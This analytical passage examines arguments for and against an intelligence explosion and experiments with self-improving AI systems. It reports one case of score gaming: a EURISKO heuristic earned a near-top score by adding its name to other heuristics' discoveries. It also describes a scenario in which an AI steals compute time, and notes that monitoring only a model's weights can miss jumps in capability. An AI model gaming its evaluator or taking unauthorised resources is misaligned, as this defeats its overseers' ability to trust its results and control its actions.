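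The third premise repeats Good's step. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people have an intelligence of 100 and can design a system with 110. The thesis implies that this system can design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, with at least 121. That system can design one with at least 133, and so on without limit.

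### How quickly the steps shrink

If every generation is 10% better than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who started the chain. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Good's observation is true in both cases, because people build a machine that can build a better one. Only the proportionality thesis rules out the second case.

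Two slower declines show that the thesis doesn't have to hold exactly.

| Size of the steps | After 10 generations | In the end | Generations to reach 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 times | No limit | 49 |
| 10%, then each 98% of the last | 2.4 times | About 130 times | 144 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.33 times | No limit | About 6 × 10^19 |
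| 10%, then each half of the last | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | Never |

The second chain passes 100 times the human level despite having a ceiling. The third has no ceiling, but it would take longer than anyone could wait to get that far. Chalmers therefore says he needs proportionality to hold only for some class of systems, and only for enough generations, perhaps 100, to reach AI++.

The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. If three successive systems score 100, 1,000 and 10,000, each is ten times as intelligent as the last. On a logarithmic scale the same systems score 2, 3 and 4, so the increases are 50% and then 33%. Chalmers acknowledges this and asks for a scale that agrees with our ordinary judgements of intelligence, but those judgements are vague about systems far more intelligent than we are.

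His main evidence for proportionality is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He calls the difference in their design ability relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed "nothing of importance". Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. If we judge design ability by results, the gap between Turing and an average person was not small. These objections are convincing. The example shows that a better designer can sometimes achieve much more, but it doesn't show how the steps change over 49 generations.

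### The obstacles Chalmers lists

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. Two others are that human intelligence might already be close to the maximum and that people might be unable to build anything better than themselves. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the maximum. He also doubts that a self-improving system would get stuck at a design that no small change would improve, because a designer can sometimes see a better, quite different design and switch to it directly.

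Another obstacle is that greater intelligence may not bring greater design ability. Chalmers avoids this problem by restating the argument for any capacity G that raises a system's ability to create systems with more G. Programming ability is a plausible example, since better programmers may write programs that are even better at programming.

Raising G may not raise the abilities people care about. A system could become a superb programmer without improving much at science or diplomacy. Chalmers's argument requires only a loose connection, in which a large enough rise in G always brings some rise in the other ability. If science improves 100-fold when programming improves 1,000-fold, and each generation programs 10% better than the last, the 100-fold gain in science would take 73 generations, instead of the 49 needed if science improved as fast as programming. But he calls the strength of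 such connections an open question, and it may differ greatly between abilities.

Systems might also be able to continue but not do so. A war or an energy shortage could interrupt the process, people could forbid it, or an AI+ might decide that creating a successor is against its interests. Chalmers thinks that if there is no explosion, the most likely reason is a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

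In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), David Chalmers answered 26 commentaries. He called the proportionality thesis the key issue and regretted that none of the commentaries had concentrated on it. He also repeated a parody that a teacher had suggested to him. If we could teach someone to be better than every existing teacher, this superteacher could teach even better teachers, causing a "teaching explosion".

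The parody is a good test because most people can see that teaching won't keep improving at an accelerating rate. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and every pupil has a human brain with a limited capacity to learn. Limited capacity is a less severe problem for AI, because a designer can give the next system more memory or a different architecture. But the argument still depends on the proportionality thesis, which assumes that a gain in the designer's ability produces a proportional gain in the next system's ability to design.

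### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky frames the same question as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much thinking ability a system gains by investing the ability it already has. He compares this return to k, the neutron multiplication factor in a nuclear pile, and describes three possible outcomes.

The "intelligence fizzle" happens if k is below 1. One argument for it is that performance rises only with the logarithm of the work invested. If 1,000 units of work produce log₂(1,000), or 9.97, units of improvement, reinvesting that gain raises it only to log₂(1,009.97), or 9.98, and further rounds add almost nothing. In Yudkowsky's scenario, even millions of artificial John von Neumanns accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and people cost less to produce and employ.

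In the "intelligence combustion" view, which Yudkowsky tentatively attributes to Hanson, k is slightly above 1. The world economy has long grown roughly exponentially because people reinvest what they discover and earn, and AIs would join them in doing so. Each AI would contribute only a tiny share of the progress. Growth would speed up gradually, perhaps until the economy doubled in somewhere between a month and a year.

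The "intelligence explosion" requires k well above 1 and short rounds. Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains did not become exponentially harder to improve. Natural selection produced these gains without itself becoming more intelligent, whereas an AI could use each improvement to look for the next. This is a reason to doubt the fizzle, but it doesn't measure k, because elapsed time is a poor measure of how much selection took place and nobody has a scale for comparing the two steps. Yudkowsky calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified".

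The Chicago pile also shows why the length of a round matters. About 0.6% of its neutrons appeared late, when fragments of split atoms broke up further. The pile needed these delayed neutrons to reach a k of 1.0006, and waiting for them is why its reaction rate took two minutes to double. According to Yudkowsky, if the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the rate would have doubled every tenth of a second, which is 1,200 times faster with the same return per round.

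In his explosion scenario, the AI's improvements resemble the immediate neutrons because they don't have to wait for a new chip factory. The AI rewrites its software and buys or steals time on existing computers. By the time it runs out of such improvements, it is clever enough to find faster ways of manufacturing. The last step is the weakest, because even a system that knew how to build better factories might have to wait for materials, equipment and test results.

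### Engineers who run on their own chips

Suppose chip engineers are themselves computer programs, and their thinking runs on the chips they design. They begin at human speed and need two years of their own time to design a chip that is twice as fast. They then move onto the new chip and think twice as fast. To them, the next design also takes two years, but only one year passes for everyone else. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total is

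2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Self-improvement could accelerate if faster machines took less time to design still faster ones. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an argument of this kind in 1985, and Chalmers quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. In Yudkowsky's version, AI engineers start at human speed and double their speed with every two years of work as they experience it. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years. After ten doublings, the engineers think 1,024 times as fast as people, and about a day and a half of the four years remains. Chalmers adds that if each generation were also 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within the same four years.

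The result assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought, however many have come before, and that the work consists entirely of thought, with no experiments or deliveries to wait for. It also assumes that manufacturing is instant, that each new chip's full speedup carries over to the engineers' thinking, and that physics never prevents a further doubling.

Changing one of these assumptions can prevent the blow-up. If the two years consist of one year of thinking and one year of manufacture, and manufacture never gets faster, the intervals shrink from 2 years to 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, approaching one year but never falling below it. The engineers still improve faster than human engineers would, but after a period of acceleration they settle into ordinary exponential growth.

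| Assumption | Years between the first doublings | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers stay at human speed | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 |
| Original thought experiment | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 |
| Half of the first two years is manufacture at a fixed speed | 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 | 12 |
| Each doubling takes 50% more thought than the last | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 7.5 |
| Each doubling takes twice as much thought as the last | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 |

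If each doubling takes 50% more thought than the last, the intervals still shrink by a quarter each time, and the blow-up comes after eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much thought, the added difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, and the intervals stay the same. If difficulty rises any faster, each doubling takes longer than the last.

The fixed year of manufacturing prevents a blow-up for the same reason as the delay in Burtsev's model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that, conversely, small improvements are enough to cause one if the time taken by each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks fast enough. Suppose each doubling of the engineers' speed raised their intelligence by just one point. They would still gain infinitely many points in four years in the original thought experiment, but would eventually gain only one point a year if manufacturing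 always took a year.

### Hanson's case from economic history

Hanson accepts that growth could become extremely fast. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes his estimates that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. The growth rate rose about 280-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, and Hanson suggests that a virtual economy might double every month or even week.

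He objects, as he did to UberTool, that growth comes from thousands of small, shared innovations and that its rate has seldom jumped. Anyone who predicted a jump whenever a new technology helped improve itself would nearly always have been wrong.

Yudkowsky's answer, that human brains stayed much the same throughout this history, does not explain where the thousands of small innovations would come from. A better reply is that a large population of AIs could produce them. In *rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author defend the possibility of rapid progress. An online discussion of the paper focused on whether copies of one researcher are as useful as different researchers. A critic argued that copies bring no new ideas or training. Davidson's co-author imagined copying Ava, a talented machine-learning researcher. Her copies could study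 different subjects, whereas a laboratory hiring from a limited pool has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The critic agreed that the first few Avas would add about as much as the original, but expected a company full of them to share all her blind spots.

Both are probably right, but about different numbers of copies. A laboratory could also copy many different researchers, which would reduce the problem of shared blind spots. This reply weakens Hanson's argument that a single project must depend on the rest of the world for ideas, but the project would still depend on others for materials and machines.

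Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter. He argued that human intelligence might eventually reach AI++ without any machines, because average IQ scores have been rising and culture keeps developing. Chalmers replied that scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years, which would be a remarkable change but far smaller than the difference between a mouse and a person.

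### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad is willing to assume that machines will approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at the required rate through several more orders of magnitude. Growth of 2% a year would take almost 350 years to multiply intelligence by 1,000. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows 1,000-fold in less than 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such growth is so unusual that claims of it need very strong evidence, not just a few suggestive examples.

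He uses world population to warn against assuming that a fast trend will continue. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth has since slowed, and projections from 2019 had it levelling off at around 11 billion people by 2100.

Thorstad's most direct argument against acceleration is that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same decline because it comes from the problems, not the researchers.

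This is right, but a decline in productivity need not stop acceleration. If transistor counts doubled every two years, there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. An 18-fold fall in productivity over that period means each doubling took about 14% more research than the last. The engineers in the thought experiment keep accelerating as long as this increase stays below 100%. At 14%, the blow-up would come after 4.7 years instead of four. The semiconductor figures therefore contradict the assumption of constant difficulty, but the engineers would still accelerate unless difficulty rises much faster in future.

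The argument from bottlenecks is stronger. Speeding up one part of the work leaves the time for the rest unchanged. Thorstad says that mining, building factories and generating power are unlikely to become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Defenders of acceleration can answer that software needs no new factories, but they must then show that software alone has enough room for improvement.

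Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey showing that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

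The game results depend heavily on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points gives a player odds of about 10 to 1, and 800 points about 100 to 1. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence. Sunehag's criterion would be more useful for studying the feedback loop, because it measures how much work a system needs for its next improvement.

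Thorstad concedes that falling research productivity may not be a serious obstacle to progress just beyond present knowledge. Davidson and his co-author argue in *rebooting the singularity* that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one and much easier to defend. The two positions are partly compatible, because AI research could speed up enough to be dangerous and then slow down long before AI reaches thousands of times human intelligence.

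### Whether faster thinking is more intelligence

Hutter asks what would explode in an intelligence explosion. If a whole virtual world ran twice as fast, its inhabitants would notice only that the outside world had slowed down. If only one inhabitant sped up, that person would have more time to think about each observation but would get fewer observations per hour of thought. The person's decisions would improve at first, but there may be a limit to how much anyone can conclude from a fixed amount of information.

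*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises a similar objection by Toby Walsh, that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, no matter how fast it thinks. This shows that speed cannot replace every missing ability. But the chip engineers can already do research, and with more time they may discover better methods. Speed could therefore increase intelligence indirectly, if there are better methods to find.

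Chalmers replies that it hardly matters what we call the difference. A being that achieved in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved in five years would be far beyond us. It would have to work about 160 million times as fast as they did. But faster thinking alone would not have finished the project in a second, because most of the budget went on factories and producing uranium and plutonium. The reply is much stronger for mathematics, where almost all of the work is thought.

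Hutter also questions whether intelligence can explode, since it may have an upper limit, as chess and checkers do at perfect play. If perfect play counts as 1 and a program's intelligence, I, rises steadily from 0 to 1 in a year, nothing dramatic happens. But if we measure intelligence as 1/(1 − I) instead, the same program scores 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven, and infinity at the end of the year. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, so the infinity comes from the choice of measure.

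The formal measure of general intelligence that Hutter uses has a maximum, but he doesn't know how close people are to it. A small numerical lead could still decide who gains power, much as a fraction of a second decides a race. Chalmers counts Hutter among the few commentators who think a singularity is likely, so Hutter's doubts are about what kind of explosion would occur and whether anyone would recognise it as an intelligence explosion.

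Many recent economic models measure how efficiently AI uses computing power, so that doubling efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this a labour explosion, since each researcher is no cleverer than before. The paper treats it as a lower estimate of what might happen, because AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

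### What divides the two sides

The disagreement is partly about how the returns to self-improvement change as a system becomes more intelligent. If each generation's improvement is 2% smaller than the last, a system could reach 100 times human intelligence, but if each is half the size of the last, the system would stay close to where it started. All the evidence so far comes from designers at or below the level of human research communities, so neither side can measure the returns above that level.

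How much of the process speeds up together may matter even more. Suppose again that half of the chip engineers' first two years is manufacture at a fixed speed, and that each doubling takes 14% more thought than the last. Ten doublings then take 12.3 years. They would take 12 years with constant difficulty, and only 4.7 with instant manufacture. At that rate of rising difficulty, the fixed year of manufacture delays the engineers far more than the added difficulty does. If manufacture took a week, or if they could improve their software without it, the result would be much closer to the original thought experiment.

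Hanson and Thorstad use history to predict how a self-improvement loop with no human in it would behave, while Yudkowsky thinks such a loop would be too different for history to be a guide. Past research is probably good evidence of how quickly problems in fields like chips and medicine get harder, because an AI would inherit the problems that people have left unsolved. It is probably much weaker evidence of how much research effort would be available, because no past discovery let people copy a trained researcher in minutes or run one at a thousand times normal speed.

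## What self-improving programs have done

People have been building programs that rewrite parts of themselves since about 1980, and these programs add to the evidence on self-improvement from chips, drugs and economic history. A rising test score alone doesn't show that such a program has become better at making improvements. A direct check would be to give the original improver and its latest version the same starting program and budget, then compare how much each improves it. Few experiments do exactly this, but several come close.

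### EURISKO

Lenat's EURISKO worked with heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "investigate extreme cases". Some heuristics proposed new ones by working on existing heuristics, including themselves. The rule about extreme cases, for example, led to one about cases close to the extremes. Lenat spent most of his conceptual effort finding a way to write heuristics that could change one another without constantly breaking.

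EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which players design fleets of spaceships within a budget. It tested its designs in simulated battles, so its evaluator was the game's rules, which it couldn't change. In 1981 it won the championship without having played a human before. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again the next year.

Lenat took part in improving EURISKO by helping to prune its heuristics, and he later gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and the program about 40%. EURISKO's own scoring was a less reliable test of its heuristics than the game. One heuristic earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable.

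Eventually EURISKO's changes stopped leading to enough further changes, and Lenat couldn't get it going again. Yudkowsky blamed a lack of insight, since its changes were either blind or the product of simple rules. Lenat concluded that a program must already know a great deal to keep learning, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand. Nobody tested either explanation by giving EURISKO more knowledge and running it again. Experiments with language models are a rough substitute, because these models have absorbed a lot of everyday knowledge and can propose changes that aren't blind.

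### Improvers that run on their own code

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to propose changes to programs. A short program called the improver takes any program and a scoring function, prompts the model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver can also run on its own code, in which case its score is the average quality of the programs it produces on a set of test tasks.

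STOP's evaluator therefore measures how well an improver improves programs, at least on those tasks. The scoring function and the model's weights stay fixed. With GPT-4 as the model, the improvers got better over a few rounds and rediscovered standard search methods such as genetic algorithms. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the same procedure made the improver worse on average. Both runs used the same starting program and evaluator, so whether the improver got better or worse depended on how good the model's proposals were.

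The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 replaces the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. It starts with one coding agent, a scaffold around a frozen language model. In each round, an agent edits its own code, and the new version attempts programming problems and then joins an archive. Any agent in the archive can become a parent later, so the search can return to a mediocre design that turns out to have better descendants. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

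Two ablations, experiments that each remove one component, help to explain these gains. In the first, the original agent wrote every modification, so later agents' gains in coding skill could not improve the modifications. Progress tapered off early, which suggests that the full system had become somewhat better at improving itself. The second removed the archive, so each round had to build on the latest version. This system also did worse, because one bad modification could spoil every round that followed.

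Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, point out that this design depends on the coincidence that editing a coding agent is itself a coding task. An agent that gets better at coding therefore tends to get better at editing agents. A system that wrote poetry could become excellent at it without getting any better at changing its own code. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, hand-written routine used the test results to select what the agent should work on next.

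Zhang and colleagues combined the agent that does the task and the agent that edits the code into one program, a hyperagent, which can rewrite both parts. They evolved hyperagents on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then had them produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The hyperagents were still effective on the new task, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that edits code. It had learned, among other things, to keep a memory of earlier attempts and to track performance.

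This is the best evidence from any of these systems that an improver got better at improving, not only at its original task. It doesn't show acceleration, because an improver can get better once and then stay at its new level. The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

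### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent's high score doesn't guarantee that its descendants will do well. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, therefore chooses parents by the combined record of each agent and all its descendants so far. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula as S/(S + F), where S is the number of successes in that record and F is the number of failures.

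Suppose agent A solves 60 of 100 problems and its descendants solve 100 of 300. Together they solve 160 of 400, so A's lineage scores 40%. Agent B solves only 50 of 100, but its descendants solve 210 of 300, so its lineage scores 65%. The search will usually choose B as the next parent, but the choice is partly random so that a lineage with few tests can still be chosen.

The measure is useful for choosing parents, but it doesn't show whether a lineage has improved. If an agent and all its descendants score 80%, the lineage scores 80% although nothing has improved. A lineage that rises from 20% to 60% scores lower.

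### Changing the evaluator

Unlike the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which keeps its tests fixed, the Red Queen Gödel Machine improves its evaluator as well as its agents. It doesn't change the language model's weights or the program that runs the search and counts the scores. In each period of the search, one evaluator grades all the agents while the system develops rival evaluators. At the end of the period, the current evaluator and its rivals grade a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as patches that people have already accepted or rejected. If a rival does best, it replaces the current evaluator, and the system erases every score that depended on the old one.

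The loop can therefore change its evaluator, but in the basic version it cannot change the standard for choosing one. This prevents an agent from succeeding by making the evaluator more lenient, if the fixed examples can reveal leniency. Measurement error can still lead the loop to accept a slightly worse evaluator. If each accuracy estimate may be off by 1 percentage point, a replacement can be up to 2 points worse than its predecessor, and several such mistakes could add up.

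Iacob and colleagues compared the Red Queen system with a search that could edit agents just as freely but kept its evaluator fixed. Both used GPT-6 Astra as the language model and worked on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. The Red Queen system added an evolving code reviewer to the benchmark's own tests. During the search, the coders used the model's low reasoning-effort setting. The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks each coder solved.

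| Reasoning effort | Astra alone | Fixed evaluator | Evolving reviewer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8 | 75.0 | 82.1 |
| Medium | 76.8 | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| High | 83.0 | 82.1 | 85.7 |

After the same amount of search, the two systems looked about equally good. The fixed-evaluator search then never found a better coder, while the other continued to improve. But the evolved scaffold's advantage over the plain model shrinks from 13.3 points at low reasoning effort to 2.7 at high effort, so the model can get much of the same benefit by reasoning for longer. The test was also probably small, since all the evolved coders' scores are multiples of 1/28. If there were only 28 held-out tasks, the gap between 82.1% and 75.0% is two tasks.

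The results are harder to interpret where no objective test exists. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 21.8% of the papers by the fixed-evaluator system's writer and 40.5% of those by the best Red Queen writer, which took about five times as much search to find. A writer found with a similar amount of search reached 38.8%. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search itself. The strictest of the other three accepted 1% of the fixed-evaluator writer's papers and 5% of the Red Queen writer's. No humans reviewed the papers. On mathematical proofs, the evolved system scored 4.33 out of 7 and a system designed by people scored 4.07, with standard errors of about 0.4. Without the evolved system's own grader on the panel, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08.

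The evolving evaluator did correct one clear bias. The paper reviewer in the fixed-evaluator system accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate for human-written ones. The Red Queen search rewarded each new reviewer for rejecting the AI-written papers that its predecessor had accepted. The final reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with 80% of the human decisions. This rule would also reward rejecting a good AI-written paper, so it works only while most of the accepted AI-written papers deserve rejection.

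The code that edits the agents can change in this system too, but the main results measure the performance of the agents it produced for coding, writing, proving and reviewing. They don't show whether a late version of the editing code would improve a new program faster than the original version would.

### Four rounds of training without people

None of the programs described so far changed the language model's weights. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) report a system that adjusted the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human intervention, aiming for a high score in a public competition on reasoning puzzles.

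In each round, eight identical coding agents trained their own versions of the model. One repeated the baseline to show how much results varied by chance, and the other seven tried different changes to the data or the training method. Another agent then read the results and rewrote the instructions for the next round, called the search policy. The starting model, the basic training code and a set of rules for revising the policy stayed fixed.

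| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The run ended with a leaderboard score of 0.86, in eighth place among about 4,000 entries. The best human entry had 0.87.

In the third round, the agents raised the internal score sharply, mostly by training on equation puzzles, where it rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The leaderboard score hardly changed. When an agent gave these puzzles less weight, the internal score on them fell, but the leaderboard score didn't. For the fourth round, the policy called for changes that might lower the internal score and raise the leaderboard score.

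Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system detected that its own measure had become misleading. That is useful behaviour, but people had prepared for it with fixed rules that made the leaderboard authoritative and the gap between the two scores a signal to watch. The system also read the leaderboard after every round, so the final 0.86 is not an independent test of what it had learned.

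The experiment resembles the direct check in that every round started from the same base model with the same number of agents, and the later policies led to better models. However, the policy also passed on the best training settings, so later rounds may have done better because the agents had more information about these puzzles, not because they were better at research. The improved model never replaced the agents that trained it. Shi and colleagues had first tried letting specialised agents build on one another's unfinished work, as a human team would, but accidental differences accumulated until nobody could tell which change had helped. They have run the four-round campaign only once.

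### Fixed and expanding sets of changes

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) shows why it can be premature to infer a ceiling from shrinking gains, such as the leaderboard gains that fell from 0.02 to 0.01 a round. A small frozen model, Qwen3.5-4B, ran inside a scaffold that changed over 13 rounds. Its score on 48 development tasks rose from 0.156 to 0.204, 0.221 and 0.225 in the first three rounds. The evaluator then rejected both changes proposed in round 4 and both proposed in round 5.

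In round 6, after appearing to settle, the system adopted a change to its tools. It later made two more such changes, and an ablation showed that all three were important. A later version of the scaffold scored 0.305, but only 0.269 after a change in how much text the model could process at once. That drop was almost as large as the largest gain in the first three rounds, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

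*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* proposes a general explanation for both flat stretches and jumps in progress. A system that chooses from a fixed set of changes will run into diminishing returns, while one that can add to the set may escape them for a time. For example, an agent might write a script that runs each test in isolation and reuse it in later rounds. The script would let the agent check patches it couldn't check before. Its progress could then jump while the model's weights stayed the same, so someone who monitored only the weights would miss the change.

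The proof relies on the earlier point that when a score has a maximum, the gains can't add up to more than the room left. If an agent starts at 0.4 and can't pass 0.9, at most 50 rounds can bring a gain of 0.01 or more. The proof is correct, but those 50 rounds could come at any time. An agent might not improve at all for 900 rounds and then gain 0.01 in each of the next 50.

The proof uses only the limit on quality, not the set of changes. For example, a program whose quality is the number it stores, and whose only possible change is to add 1, has a fixed set of changes, yet its gains never shrink because quality has no limit. Conversely, an expanding set can't produce endless equal gains if quality has a fixed maximum. The other half of the argument is that quality grows without bound if the set expands "enough to sustain" a minimum gain in each round. This assumes the gain instead of deriving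 it from the expansion. The theorem therefore distinguishes bounded from unbounded quality. *Audit the Scaffold* openly states the separate assumption that a new scaffold can enlarge what a frozen model can reach.

A related claim, that picking the best answer from several agents can't beat the best single agent's ceiling, is true only in the sense its proof uses, where an agent's ceiling is the highest quality it reaches on any task. Suppose one agent solves only the odd-numbered tasks and another solves only the even-numbered ones. Each solves half the tasks, but a program that used both and could recognise the right answer would solve all of them.

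*Audit the Scaffold* reports results that are consistent with diminishing returns but don't show what causes them. Two language models, Claude Haiku and the stronger Claude Sonnet, each had up to four attempts at 55 software problems. Sonnet's average gain was 0.156 on the second attempt, 0.068 on the third and 0.029 on the fourth, while Haiku's was 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033. But an agent stopped as soon as it had solved a problem, so later attempts covered fewer, harder problems, and the averages would have fallen even if there were no ceiling on improvement. In 401 sessions of real AI-assisted programming, the amount of code changed also fell as a session went on. It fell in much the same way in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, as programmers made large changes first and then polished them.

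*Audit the Scaffold* specifies the experiment that could decide the matter but doesn't run it. Researchers would keep the model fixed, give it more powerful scaffolds one at a time, and record whether it solves problems it could never solve before. The paper also cites work by Xue and Yang, who let language models design their own improvement procedure. A strong model did better this way than with procedures written by people, but a medium one did worse. STOP's results with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 follow the same pattern. Freedom to expand the scaffold seems to help only when the model is good enough to use it.

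### Model collapse

When a model's output becomes the training data for the next model, the process can settle in a worse state than it started in, which researchers call model collapse. A bag of five red and five blue balls shows how this can happen even if no step is biased. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. After ten draws, they fill a new bag with ten balls of the colours they noted, then repeat the process with that bag.

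The new bag might contain six red balls and four blue ones. Neither colour has an advantage, but eventually a bag will contain only one colour, and every bag after it will be the same. We can measure variety by the chance that two draws from a bag differ in colour, if we put the first ball back. This chance starts at 50% and on average falls by a tenth of its value each generation, to about 17% after ten generations and 0.3% after 50.

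Rare things disappear first. If a term makes up one word in 1,000 and the next model trains only on 1,000 randomly chosen words, there is a 37% chance that the term never appears in them, in which case the model can't learn or reproduce it.

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare parts of the original data distribution and degenerate. The outcome is very different if some of the original data stay available for training.

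| How each new bag is made | Variety at the start | Average variety in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Ten draws from the latest bag | 50% | 0% |
| Each ball comes from the original or the latest bag, with equal chance | 50% | 44% |
| Keep every earlier ball and add ten new draws | 50% | 47% |

A lost colour can return if half the draws come from the original bag, and no colour is ever lost if nothing is removed from the bag. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar effect in language models in 2024. Performance got worse when the output of each generation of models replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to that data.

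Keeping real data doesn't remove every problem. In their paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues cite a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny fraction of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from helping. The two findings are compatible. A larger sample reduces accidental losses like those in the bag, but if 1% of the data comes from a source with a systematic error, a sample ten times as large contains that error in the same proportion.

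Checking a model's answers before training the next model on them changes where the process settles. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and a program discards the wrong answers, the next model trains only on correct ones. But if the question can be solved by two valid methods, both pass the check, and one can still disappear by chance. Questions that the model never answers correctly add nothing to the training data, so it may never learn to solve them.

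*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes similar problems in systems where one model invents tasks for another. Such systems can keep working if they control what enters the training data and tie the reward to something real. Otherwise the task-setting model may keep producing the same narrow range of tasks. Chen and colleagues add that nobody has established the minimum outside information such a loop needs to avoid degrading.

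### Whether better evaluators bring more improvement

Chen and colleagues drew on a collection of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 to rank the evaluators that self-improving systems use, from most to least reliable.

| Evaluator | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A program that checks proofs | Whether the result was worth proving |
| Execution | Running code against tests | Errors that no test covers |
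| Learned judge | Another model's rating | Faults that the judge can't recognise |
| Self-assessment | The model's own confidence | Confident mistakes |

They claim that the strength of self-improvement follows this ranking, though they call it a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law". Some experiments support the claim, particularly for the bottom of the table. In one they cite, language models criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside information. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, so the models were increasingly rewording what they already had. After a single check against an outside source in the third round, they began adding new information again. Another study found that self-rewarding systems give too much credit to mistakes the model is confident about, and so reinforce them.

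Other results in the same survey don't fit this pattern. Lin trained models to write code using rewards from objective checks, and their success rate rose and then collapsed in the same run, sometimes almost to zero. A reliable evaluator therefore doesn't guarantee stable learning. Near the other end of the ranking, Self-Verified Distillation improved results in mathematics, science and coding by training a model on answers it had checked itself. Another method improved code generation without checking the answers at all. These gains are real despite a weak or absent evaluator, but they may run out early, since they could come from bringing out abilities the model already had.

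The ranking also leaves out how closely an evaluator matches the goal. A-Evolve-Training had two scores for the same kind of puzzle, and only one stayed useful. EURISKO's simulated battles belong near the top of the table, but the program eventually stopped making progress. STOP got better or worse under the same evaluator depending on the language model. In these cases, the limit came from the quality of the proposed changes or the choice of target.

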